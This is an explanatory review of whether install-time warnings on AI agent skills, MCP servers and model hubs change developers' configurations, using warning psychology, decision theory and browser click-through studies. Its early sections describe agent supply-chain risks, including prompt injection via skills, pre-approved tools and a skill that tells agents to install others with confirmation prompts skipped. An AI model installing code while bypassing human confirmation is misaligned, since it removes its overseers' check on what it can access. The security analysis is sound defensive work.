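# Do safety warnings shown at install time change how developers set up AI agents?

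## What developers see when they add a tool, skill or model to an agent

An install-time warning is a risk message that appears when someone adds a tool, skill, package or model, before it first runs. Browsers, phone app stores and package managers have shown such messages for many years. Registries and coding tools now show them to developers setting up AI agents, as a risk rating on a download page, scan results in a terminal, or a dialog with a command to approve. It is unclear whether these messages change what developers install and how much access they grant, or mostly change who takes the blame afterwards. Few researchers have tested them directly on agent tools, so much of the evidence comes from related cases.

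### What setting up an agent involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands in a terminal. The developer who sets up an agent chooses either a model hosted by a company or one to download. The developer then adds tools, often through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. One server might give the agent access to a database, and another might give it access to a calendar. The developer may also add skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads and follows.

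The developer also sets the agent's credentials, such as the keys and passwords it uses to log in to other services, and its permissions, which determine what it may do without a person's approval. Finally, the developer chooses the level of isolation. The agent can run directly on the developer's machine, or inside a container or virtual machine that limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. All these choices together make up the agent configuration.

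Skills, MCP servers and models mostly come from registries, which are sites or services where people find and install them. Two skill registries come up often below: skills.sh, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, and ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) notes that a registry called a "curated marketplace" is often just a file listing other people's code repositories, and that its curator may have looked only at names and descriptions.

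The risk of adding a skill depends on the rest of the agent's configuration. A skill has no access of its own. *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), published by Snyk, a security company that sells scanning for such skills, says a skill "inherits all the permissions of the agent itself". The same skill is therefore a small risk in an agent that runs in a container without credentials and a large one in an agent that holds the keys to a production system, but a rating on the skill's page is the same in both cases.

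### One installation, step by step

A developer who wants a web design guidelines skill from Vercel's own collection can use Vercel Labs' installer, *skills*. Its documentation gives the command `npx skills add vercel-labs/agent-skills`, with an option to pick one skill by name.

1. The program `npx` downloads the installer from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and runs it. Unless the developer names a version, it takes the latest one. So the first outside code runs before any message about the skill has appeared.
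2. The installer locates the skill. It accepts a GitHub repository, a GitLab address, any other git address or a folder on the same machine. It also detects which coding agents the developer has. By default it will put the skill in the current project, where the whole team gets it through version control; the `-g` flag makes the skill available in all of the developer's projects instead.
3. The installer displays the audit results and the risk level, and the developer goes ahead or backs out. This is the install-time warning.
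4. The installer puts the files in place. For a project it also writes a lock file, which, according to skills.sh's *npx-skills*, records the skill's source and a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents.
5. In later sessions most agents load the description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on each turn. Text by the skill's author now sits among those instructions even if the developer never uses the skill.
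6. When the agent activates the skill, the full instructions load too, and the agent may run the skill's scripts through its terminal.

The skill gains access in steps 5 and 6. If the developer has already approved terminal commands, file edits and network use for the session, the skill has all three. Some skill formats allow more access, as *Skills registry threat models* explains. A skill can list tools that the agent software treats as pre-approved while the skill is active. With some agents, a skill can also declare packages from several package managers, so one installation triggers several others, each with its own install scripts. Some agents run a command in the skill file before the model has seen anything.

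All of this can happen without malice. Most skills that use a terminal or a key need it to work. But the developer at step 3 is deciding about text and code that the agent will use later, with permissions set in other decisions.

### The warnings now in use

Three security companies audit the skills listed on skills.sh. According to skills.sh's *Auditing Skills*, Gen looks for remote code execution, prompt injection (text that hijacks the agent's instructions) and data theft, Socket checks dependencies, and Snyk checks credentials, external dependencies and outside content. Each company gives a skill a Pass, Warn or Fail. The results appear on the skill's page and, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, version 1.4.0 and later of the installer also show them before installation. Vercel hides skills flagged as malicious from the leaderboard and search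 results. A developer who goes directly to a hidden skill's page sees a warning but can still install the skill.

The same label can apply to skills with very different risks. On March 25, 2026, Snyk gave a Fail and a high risk level to a skill for checking packages with the command-line tool of Socket, another auditor. Snyk's *socket-inspect* (2026) lists three findings: the skill reads public web pages whose content could influence the agent, it runs the latest version of an outside package, and its text contains a working access token. Only the token finding has high severity, and the skill's documentation describes the token as a public demo token with limited permissions. A developer who reads these details might reasonably install the skill, but the "Fail" label alone doesn't distinguish it from a skill that steals credentials.

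ClawHub separates risk level from audit status, two ratings that skills.sh tends to combine. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the risk level (Low, Medium or High) describes how much power a release has when used as intended, while the audit status describes how to react. The statuses are Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, plus Pending and Error for unfinished audits. A skill that publishes posts may have a Review status and Medium risk simply because it can act through the user's account.

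According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the install command refuses community releases that ClawHub has found malicious or blocked. After a Review result, it prints the audit overview and a link to the details, then continues the installation without asking for confirmation. Releases from official publishers bypass the check. OpenClaw's *Skills*, an earlier version of the documentation, described a stricter procedure in which "risky" releases required review and an automated command needed a special flag to continue after it. The old and new categories may not match exactly, but at least some releases that once required an acknowledgement now seem to get only a printed notice.

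Developers who configure their own install policy in OpenClaw can also get a much firmer warning. If the policy returns a warning, the developer must type a confirmation that includes the skill's name, and an automated command stops unless someone has added an acknowledgement flag. If the policy blocks the install, no flag can override it.

ClawHub's labels have changed over time, which complicates any comparison of behaviour before and after. An older ClawHub page, *AgentAudit*, showed "Benign" from the malware service VirusTotal beside "Suspicious" from OpenClaw's own scanner, followed by a long paragraph advising users to inspect the scripts and try the skill in a sandbox first. Another older page carried the banner "Skill flagged — suspicious patterns detected" above a ready-made prompt for users to paste into OpenClaw so that the agent would install the skill.

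The common warning for MCP servers is a consent dialog, which does not assess whether the particular server is safe. Some applications let a developer add a local server, one that runs on the developer's own machine, with a single click on a link. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires such an application to show the full command it will run, identify the operation as potentially dangerous, wait for explicit approval, and let the developer cancel. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox with few privileges.

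This rule goes back to a July 2025 proposal, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025). Visual Studio Code and Cursor, two widely used code editors, already had such dialogs at the time. The proposal lists among the remaining risks that "users may approve malicious commands despite warnings". Anyone who can read an attacker's command in the dialog can see if it copies private keys to a website, but a command that starts a package with an innocent name doesn't show what the package does.

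Coding tools also ask developers whether they trust a project's folder when they open it. This dialog concerns the folder as a whole, but it is usually the only gate for skills that arrive inside a repository, according to *Skills registry threat models*. The skills.sh installer puts skills in the project by default, so one developer can see the audit results, install a skill and commit it. Colleagues who later download the project get the same skill but see only the folder dialog. *Skills registry threat models* calls this dialog a weak gate because users click through it reflexively, which is plausible, but the article doesn't measure it.

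Model hubs have older versions of the same idea. Some models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, come with their own Python code. Its Transformers library runs that code only if the developer consents, normally by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. Model pages often include this option in their sample code, so a developer who pastes the sample consents without reading any warning. The file format is another risk, because many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can execute code as soon as a program opens the file. Hugging Face scans for suspicious pickle contents and marks the files on the model's page, but a script that downloads the model by name doesn't display that page. Hugging Face also promotes safetensors, an alternative format that stores only data.

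### How a runtime approval prompt differs

A runtime approval prompt is a request to allow one action, such as running a command or editing a file, while the agent is working. People easily confuse it with an install-time warning, since both may have a button marked "allow". The two differ in how often they appear, what the person knows when answering, and how long the answer lasts.

An install-time warning normally appears once for each item, while runtime prompts can appear many times in one session, depending on the permissions. At installation, the developer knows the item's name, its source and perhaps an audit result, but cannot know what the agent will do with it. At runtime, the developer sees a specific command during a specific task. The developer then knows more about the action but often less about its origin, because a command that a skill suggested looks like any other command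 from the agent.

After a developer accepts an install-time warning, the tool, skill or model it covered may change. For many skills, a "version" is whatever is in the repository at the moment of download. Updates commonly reinstall everything without asking the developer again, even when the new version requires more access. *Skills registry threat models* gives the example of a small update that adds a cloud service's secret key to the list of credentials a skill needs. A skill's name may also pass to a new owner. If a skill fetches instructions from a website each time it runs, whoever controls the website can change them without any update. ClawHub is a partial exception, since OpenClaw repeats the trust check before updates.

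Either kind of check can also take the place of the other. When a developer installs a skill with pre-approved tools, that one approval replaces runtime prompts that the developer would otherwise have approved or refused one at a time. The reverse happens when an agent installs a skill without install-time prompts. For example, find-skills, a skill that helps agents search for other skills, includes instructions to install them with the flags `-g -y`, and `-y` skips all confirmation prompts. Mondoo's *find-skills* (2026), an assessment by another security vendor, rates the skill as high risk for this reason and lists it at 3 million installs, though installs are a poor measure of the number of people. The only remaining check is then the runtime prompt for the install command, if the developer has not already approved such commands for the session.

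### What would count as a change in behaviour

A developer who takes a warning seriously can respond in several ways besides cancelling the installation, and a study that measures only one response will miss the others.

| Outcome | What the developer does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Not installing | Drops the item and does without it | The item is still absent days later, from any source |
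| Choosing another tool | Installs a substitute for the same job | A record of the search and of what the developer installed instead |
| Granting less access | Withholds a credential, or narrows the permissions | The permission settings and keys in the final configuration |
| Isolating the agent | Moves it to a container, a virtual machine or a spare account | Where the agent in fact runs |
| Pinning a version | Fixes the item to reviewed contents, so that updates need a new decision | A commit or hash in the lock file that the installer enforces |

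Pinning does not guarantee the same contents at the next install if the lock file records only a name and a version number. Few skill loaders record the exact commit.

Click-through rate, the share of warnings after which the person continues anyway, is a poor measure for agent tools, although it is the easiest to collect and the usual one in research on warnings. If a developer reads the findings, removes a production key from the agent's environment and then continues, the warning is counted as ignored, even though this is roughly what ClawHub advises for a "Review" result. The measure also counts a warning as successful when a developer cancels and then copies the same skill from GitHub by hand. There is no click to count when the installer prints a notice and continues without asking, or when the agent runs the installer with prompts switched off.

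A click also doesn't show what the developer would have done without the warning. Some developers who cancel would have dropped the tool anyway, and some who continue had already put their agent in a container. To tell whether the warning caused either choice, a researcher needs to compare the finished configurations of developers who saw it with those of a comparison group that didn't.

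## Theory: what must happen for a warning to change a decision

Comparing finished configurations can show that a warning had an effect, but not why. Psychologists who study safety labels have described the steps between a message and an action, which helps explain why some warnings are never read or understood. For a developer who has read and understood the warning, decision theory explains when it should change their choice and when it is sensible to carry on.

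### From the scanner to the developer

Research on warnings relies heavily on the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues proposed in the 1990s. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who must notice it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated before any behaviour follows (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002, *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*). The process can stop at any of the receiver's stages, according to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001). *Preface to the Special Issue*, by Mayhorn and Wogalter, summarises a later version that separates switching attention to a warning from keeping it there, and adds the influence of the surroundings.

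Suppose a developer wants a skill that writes release notes and posts them to the team's chat. A security company has given the skill a Fail because it sends text to an outside server, and the installer prints that result in the terminal.

The source of the warning is the security company. Wogalter and colleagues report from earlier experiments that the name on a warning affects how believable people find it and how hazardous they think the product is. A developer who has never heard of the auditor, or who knows that it sells scanning, may discount the result. Skills.sh can also show a Fail from one auditor beside Passes from the other two.

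The channel is the terminal, so the message reaches only someone who is watching it. If an agent runs the installer, that may be nobody. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* adapted C-HIP to computer security and added interference, which includes technical faults and deliberate attacks on the message. For example, someone publishing a malicious skill could paste a picture of a Pass badge into the skill's description.

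Next, the developer must notice the warning. Colour, borders and bold print help people notice a warning, clutter makes it harder to find, and warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with. The installer's message appears close to the decision to install, but the hazard arises when the agent uses the skill, perhaps weeks later. Cranor distinguishes active warnings, which interrupt the task, from passive ones, which people can easily overlook. The notice that OpenClaw prints after a Review result is passive, while the typed confirmation under a custom install policy is active.

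A developer who notices the "Fail" may not learn much from it. According to Wogalter and colleagues, a complete warning has a signal word, a description of the hazard, the consequences, and instructions for avoiding them. "Fail" is only a signal word. A fuller message would be: "This skill sends your commit messages to its author's server. Any passwords in them could leak. Use it only on public repositories." Some signal words are also hard to tell apart. People reliably rank DANGER above NOTICE, but the difference between WARNING and CAUTION is much less clear to them, and the same may well be true of "Warn" and "Review."

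Whether developers believe a warning and are motivated to act on it depends largely on their experience, expertise and competing work. Familiarity with a product lowers both the risk people perceive and the likelihood that they comply, so a developer who has installed forty skills without visible trouble is less likely to heed the warning on the next one. Cranor expects experts to understand complicated instructions better than novices, but also to second-guess warnings and sometimes wrongly conclude that the danger is small. Even a developer who believes the warning may ignore it to finish release notes due that afternoon.

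The last stage, behaviour, can fail too. The developer may decide to keep the skill but block its network access, then find that the agent has no setting to do this for a single skill. The developer may also move the agent to a container and be unable to tell whether the chat password moved with it. Cranor treats both problems as design faults, because the person has already made the safer choice.

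If attention, comprehension, belief, motivation and behaviour each succeeded 80% of the time, to use an invented figure, the whole chain would succeed about 33% of the time. Making the warning impossible to overlook would raise that to only 41%. Real stages aren't this independent, and Cranor presents her framework as a checklist whose steps people may skip or repeat. Almost any disappointing result can be blamed on one stage or another, so C-HIP is more useful for finding where a warning might fail than for predicting how large its effect will be. It also barely addresses whether compliance is the right choice.

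### When a developer who believes the warning should still install

Let p be the chance that the skill causes harm, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit of installing it compared with the next best option. On average, the developer gains by installing if p × L < B, or equivalently, if p < B/L. If a good substitute exists, B is small, so even a slight risk justifies switching. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, apply the same rule to forecasts: one should take a risk when its probability times the loss is below the cost of avoiding it. The rule assumes that only the average outcome matters, so a developer who would be ruined by one bad loss should be more cautious.

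A close parallel in medicine is the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating, which Pauker and Kassirer described in 1975. A test is therefore useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states. Likewise, if B and L stay the same, a warning matters only if it moves p across the threshold B/L.

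Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds, the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (share of harmful skills flagged ÷ share of harmless skills flagged)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one skill in 1,000 is harmful, and a scanner flags 80% of harmful skills and 5% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio for a warning is 80% / 5% = 16. A warning therefore raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to 16:999, so the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%. A Pass lowers that chance from 0.1% to about 0.02%. The table applies these invented figures to three developers who each gain $50 from the same skill.

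| Where the agent runs | Loss if harmful | B/L | No audit (0.1%) | After a warning (1.6%) | After a Pass (0.02%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container without credentials | $200 | 25% | Install | Install | Install |
| Laptop with a project key | $20,000 | 0.25% | Install | Don't install | Install |
| Machine with production keys | $100,000 | 0.05% | Don't install | Don't install | Install |

All three developers may have read and believed the warning, but it changes the decision only for the one with the laptop. The developer with the container is right to click through it.

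Instead of cancelling, the laptop developer could move the agent to the container. This cuts the possible loss to $200, so even at a 1.6% chance of that loss, the expected harm is about $3. Installing the skill there is better than doing without it if the developer values the time and trouble of moving at less than about $47.

A consent dialog that appears for every MCP server is as likely to appear for a harmless server as for a harmful one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore one, and its appearance is no evidence about p. The dialog can still affect the decision if the command it displays looks wrong, or if it reminds the developer how much the agent can access and so corrects their estimate of L.

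### Hits, false alarms and where to set the threshold

Flagging a harmful skill is a hit, passing a harmful skill is a miss, and flagging a harmless skill is a false alarm. Most scanners in effect give each skill a score and warn when it is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful skills but also flags more harmless ones, until the scanner flags everything. Raising it does the reverse, until the scanner flags nothing.

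If the scanner's maker raises the threshold so that the scanner flags 50% of harmful skills and 0.5% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio rises to 100, and a warning means a 9% chance of harm instead of 1.6%. But because the scanner now misses half the harmful skills, a skill rated Pass still has about a 0.05% chance of being harmful, which is right at the limit for the developer with production keys. The limits in the table differ by a factor of 500, so a registry that sets one threshold for everybody will suit some developers badly.

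False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this for software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from real intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson thought operators would then learn to ignore all alarms, though he didn't test this. The same calculation with registry data depends on how accurate the scanners are.

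### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

The decision rule leaves out the effort of paying attention. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley argued that users who reject security advice are often behaving rationally. If advice reduces the chance of suffering harm H by Δp, it is worth following only if the burden of following it is smaller than the expected harm it prevents, Δp × H. Security experts tend to judge advice against the worst-case harm rather than the average harm users experience.

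Herley compares the time security advice takes with the time it could save. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours cleaning up, the average loss is just under one second per user per day. Advice that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack. For phishing, he used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim each year. At 10 hours per victim, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user a year. Reading web addresses carefully for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times what it would save if it prevented every attack. Herley put direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, and banks generally reimbursed them.

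Herley also found no evidence that browser certificate errors, the warnings that appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity, had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites seldom used certificates, so they didn't trigger the warning, while legitimate sites with expired certificates did.

Install-time warnings can have advantages over this advice because they appear only when someone installs something, not every day, and can single out particular items. Herley recommended aiming advice at people at risk. With the invented figures above, the laptop developer's expected loss after a warning is about $315, against a benefit of $50. Spending five minutes reading the findings, at $60 an hour, costs $5. Heeding the warnings means giving up about 62 harmless skills for each harmful one avoided, but those 62 are worth only $3,100, much less than the $20,000 loss. For the developer with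 the container, reading also costs $5 but can't change the decision. Herley's inequality therefore doesn't rule out warnings in general as worthwhile. Applying it requires an estimate of how often harm happens, and without one, whoever issues a warning is guessing whether it is worth heeding.

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) supports a loose version of Herley's view that people weigh costs and risks. The researchers invited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told participants the chance of a hack (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much protection an extra login code would give, then compared each choice with the time it took. Slightly more than half of the choices were the best ones financially, and people chose better at higher risks. But prior behaviour explained about 35% of the variation in choices, more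 than knowledge of costs or stated risks did, because participants tended to stick with their first decision. The experiment also gave people exact probabilities, which no skill warning in current use does.

### When someone else bears the loss

A choice that is rational for one person may be costly for others. A customer whose bank refunds stolen money gains almost nothing by preventing the theft, but the bank benefits. Herley partly anticipated this objection by comparing the total cost of following advice with total direct losses, whoever paid them. On his figures, reading web addresses still costs more than those losses. He also acknowledged that indirect losses can exceed the amount stolen. For example, if a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 each, the bank would pay $48 million.

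The reply is stronger for developers, because one compromised machine can expose a whole company and the people who use its software. Suppose an incident would cost the laptop developer $500, mostly in lost time and embarrassment, and cost the employer and its customers the other $19,500. The developer's limit is now $50/$500, or 10%, while the limit for everyone together is still 0.25%. At the 1.6% chance of harm after the warning, installing is worthwhile for the developer but not for the group. Clearer wording won't change that, because the developer already understands the risk.

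An employer can close this gap by making the developer share the loss, by rewarding caution, or by taking the decision away. Cranor lists rewards and punishments among the ways to motivate people in organisations. Appeals to the common good look less promising. *Why Do They Do What They Do* (Fagan and Khan, 2016), a survey of 290 people about ordinary advice such as updating software, found that individual reasons outweighed social ones.

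A warning can raise the developer's personal loss without changing p. Once the installer has recorded that the developer saw a Fail and continued, the developer may expect more blame if something goes wrong. This could discourage risky installations, or it could lead developers to refuse useful tools because the employer gets the benefit and they would get the blame. If developers don't expect anyone to consult the record, the warning may change nothing until after an incident.

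### Disbelief and inattention

Repeated warnings can lose their effect because people stop believing them or stop noticing them. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms make people less likely to believe the next alarm. Habituation, the loss of attention through repetition, can happen even if every warning is correct.

A resident of Carnation, a town with a history of false siren alarms, told Nautilus that she would still feel a "rush of panic" at the siren but would wait to find out whether it was real. She still noticed the siren but no longer believed it right away. By contrast, the experiment in *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to frequent, harmless notifications carried over to a security warning that participants saw only once, especially if the two looked alike. No false alarm had given them reason to distrust that warning. Habituation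 to a package manager's usual output might likewise carry over to an audit result that looks similar.

A developer who has lost belief in warnings has, in terms of Bayes' rule, lowered the likelihood ratio. How far it should fall depends on what the warning claimed. If a warning means a 1.6% chance of harm, 50 warnings in a row will all be false 45% of the time, so such a run is weak evidence against the scanner. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, makes the same point about unlikely catastrophes. But if a label implies that harm is more likely than not, ten false alarms in a row should destroy confidence in it. Developers also seldom learn whether a warning was false. A skill that quietly copied a password looks just like one that did nothing wrong, so developers may stop trusting a scanner that deserved their trust.

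Bolton and Katok tested how the form of a message affects this loss of belief. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. When paying cost 75 tokens, most players without a forecast took the risk, much as most developers presumably install by default. Players who received only a recommendation to pay did so 62% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw only the probability of a loss and 82% for those who saw both. False alarms reduced later compliance in every format, but most when players saw only a recommendation. A follow-up found little evidence that explaining how the recommendations worked could replace showing the probabilities. The recommendations were right at least three times in four on average, much more often than a warning about rare harm is likely to be.

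Disbelief and habituation need different remedies. To counter disbelief, a registry can reduce false alarms, state probabilities, or explain mistakes afterwards. According to Mackie's briefing note *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (2023), which draws on Breznitz, people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond as readily to the next warning. The usual remedies for habituation are fewer messages and a more varied appearance. Wogalter and colleagues cite a study in which people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from rotating warnings on labels than from a single label. Changing how warnings look won't restore trust in an inaccurate scanner, and developers who no longer notice warnings won't benefit from a better scanner. Showing fewer false alarms may help with both problems, so it is hard to tell from click-through rates alone which one a registry had. Researchers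 can separate them by asking people what the warning said and how likely they thought it was to be right.

### Predictions to test

These theories lead to several predictions about install-time warnings:

- Developers will heed warnings more often when a comparable tool is easy to find, because they give up little by switching.
- Among developers who would otherwise install, those whose agents hold valuable credentials will respond more than those who work in isolated containers. Some of that response will be narrower access or better isolation rather than cancelled installations.
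- Warnings with a specific hazard and a workable instruction will change more configurations than a bare "Fail" or "High risk". Messages that appear for every item will change few.
- If employers or customers bear most of the loss, better wording will have less effect than blocks, defaults or personal consequences.
- If disbelief is the main problem, compliance will fall after false alarms and recover as accuracy improves. If habituation is, compliance will fall with the number of messages, even accurate ones, and recover when their appearance changes.
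- If warnings mostly shift blame, registries will collect more acknowledgements while the finished configurations stay the same as those of developers who saw no warning.

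## Field measurements of browser and phone warnings

The largest body of evidence on how people respond to warnings outside the laboratory comes from web browsers, because a browser can record every warning it shows and what the user does next. The closest older parallel to an install-time warning for AI agents comes from phones. Just before installing an app, earlier versions of Android listed what it could access. Most of the people in these studies weren't developers, but their behaviour is relevant to several of the predictions above.

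### How often people click through browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), counted more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed during ordinary browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013. They used telemetry, the usage statistics that a browser sends to its maker if the user agrees. The study covered malware, phishing and certificate warnings, all of which filled the page and could be bypassed. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on Google's list of dangerous sites, which is very rarely wrong. Certificate warnings concern a site's identity and may be caused by an attacker on the network, or just by an expired certificate or a badly configured server.

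| Click-through rate | All users | Windows | Linux | Nightly builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, Firefox | 7.2% | 7.1% | 18.2% | 7.1% |
| Malware, Chrome | 23.2% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Phishing, Firefox | 9.1% | 8.9% | 34.8% | 25.9% |
| Phishing, Chrome | 18.0% | 17.9% | 31.0% | 20.4% |
| Certificate, Firefox | 33.0% | 32.5% | 58.7% | 43.0% |
| Certificate, Chrome | 70.2% | 71.1% | 64.2% | 74.0% |

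The Firefox certificate figures all come from nightly builds, which are test versions that change every day. The Linux figure is based on only 58 warnings.

In five of the six cases, people heeded most of the warnings. Firefox users ignored fewer than a tenth of malware and phishing warnings but a third of certificate warnings, which fits the idea that people heed warnings more when they are usually right. Chrome users ignored 70.2% of certificate warnings, and accuracy doesn't explain the difference from Firefox, since both browsers warned about the same kinds of error.

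The clickthrough rate for Chrome's malware warnings also varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suspected that this happened because Chrome warned about a whole page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a listed site. Firefox silently blocked only the bad part. Chrome users therefore sometimes saw a malware warning on a well-known site and may have trusted the site over the warning. Similarly, developers who see a warning about a popular skill with one bad dependency may trust the skill over the warning.

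The figures for technical users are the most relevant to developers. Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warnings almost four times as often as Windows users. Malware is rarer on Linux, which could justify ignoring a malware warning, but phishing works on any system. People on nightly builds clicked through more than half of Chrome's malware warnings. But Linux users heeded Chrome's malware warnings more often than Windows users did, and nightly users of Firefox heeded its malware warnings as often as everyone else. Akhawe and Felt assumed, without checking, that people on test versions are more technically skilled. The results are weak evidence that developers heed warnings less than the public does, and they give no reason to expect developers to heed them more.

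Some users clearly paid attention to what the warning said. Chrome named the specific certificate error in its main text, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an untrusted issuer. Firefox put the error in a second dialog, where 78% to 88% of people continued regardless of the error. People opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details". If developers behave similarly, most of those who see a "Fail" will never learn that the worst finding concerns a public demo token.

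Users also decided quickly. Of the Chrome users who continued past a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked through the most common error fastest, which is consistent with fatigue, although laboratory experiments can test that more directly.

### Why a click-through may not be a mistake

Telemetry didn't record which site a person was visiting or what had caused the warning. Someone opening a familiar page with a self-signed certificate counts the same as someone sending a password to an attacker. For malware and phishing this hardly matters, because nearly every warning is correct and the ideal click-through rate is close to zero. For certificates, a high rate could mean that people ignore real attacks or that they recognise false alarms. Click-through rates are hard to interpret for the same reason when a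 skill scanner flags many harmless skills.

Turning back is ambiguous too, since the user may open the same page in another browser. The people who agree to send statistics may also differ from those who don't. Akhawe and Felt thought people who agree might be more inclined to click through dialogs, in which case the true click-through rates are lower.

The larger difficulty in applying these rates to agent tools is that browser users usually lose little by leaving a web page, since another site often has the same information. In the decision rule, B is small for them. A developer who must connect an agent to the company's database may find only one suitable MCP server, and giving it up could mean abandoning the task. That developer has reason to continue more often than an equally worried browser user.

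### The redesign of Chrome's certificate warning

Google's researchers tried to measure how much of the 37-point gap in click-through rates between Chrome and Firefox came from the warning's design. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to the standard certificate warning or one of six alternatives, and recorded 130,754 displays over ten days. People clicked through 67.9% of the standard warnings and 56.1% of those that copied Firefox's design. Firefox also had a final confirmation dialog, where about 15% of people turned back. After accounting for that dialog, the researchers attributed 12 to 20 of the 37 points to design.

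Most of the individual features tested had almost no effect. Click-through on Chrome's own warning stayed between 66.5% and 68.9% with a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light. Removing the human figure from the copy of the Firefox warning, or restyling it in Google's colours, changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. The copy required two clicks to continue, and 98% of people who made the first also made the second. An extra "Are you sure?" in an installer would probably stop few developers. Typing the skill's name, as OpenClaw can require, takes more effort and might stop more.

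A much larger change came from opinionated design. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) uses this term for visual cues that promote the recommended choice, so that people can recognise it without reading. The new warning had a bright blue button for going back to safety and a plain grey link for continuing, which appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". The researchers also replaced the technical text with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

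A randomised experiment on test versions of Chrome separated the effect of a warning's text from that of its design. People heeded 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with the new text in the old design, and 58.3% of those with both the new text and the new design. The last figure was 53.3% when the background was yellow instead of grey. When Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

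Understanding improved much less. The researchers collected 7,537 answers to short survey questions about mock warnings. When asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, 49.2% of people who saw the new text correctly chose a hacker reading the email over malware infecting the computer, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the old text. Guessing would have scored 50%. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% identified bank statements as the data at risk, the same share as with the old text. Most thought everything was at risk, including documents on their own computer. But with either text, people judged an attack more likely to succeed during online banking than while watching films, so they had some sense of when a warning mattered.

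These results are evidence against relying on better wording, but they don't show whether naming a specific hazard works better than a bare "Fail", because the old Chrome text already mentioned an attacker and the new one was deliberately general. They do suggest that a registry could reduce installations of flagged skills by making "Cancel" the prominent button. Some of the skills that developers then gave up would be harmless, though, and Felt and colleagues could not tell whether the more cautious Chrome users were avoiding attacks or false alarms. Such a design would also push the developer with an isolated container towards the wrong choice. A prominent "Install in a container" button might be better for both that developer and the one with production keys, although nobody tested anything like it in Chrome.

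### How long a browser should remember a decision

Another difference was that Firefox by default permanently remembered that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome didn't. Akhawe and Felt gave the example of someone who leaves one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times. That person has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour.

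In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt used 1.6 million warnings to test six periods for which Chrome could store a user's decision to continue past a warning. Besides adherence, they measured a "regret rate", which is how often people who had continued past a warning turned back when they met the same one after their decision had expired. This measure is imperfect because someone may turn back just because they were distracted.

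| How long Chrome stored the decision | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Storing decisions for longer spares people repeated false alarms but also leaves mistakes in place longer. Weinberger and Felt accepted a rise in regret of up to five points, and one week gave the highest adherence within that limit. After Google released the one-week policy in September 2015, adherence was 71.8% and regret 18.2%.

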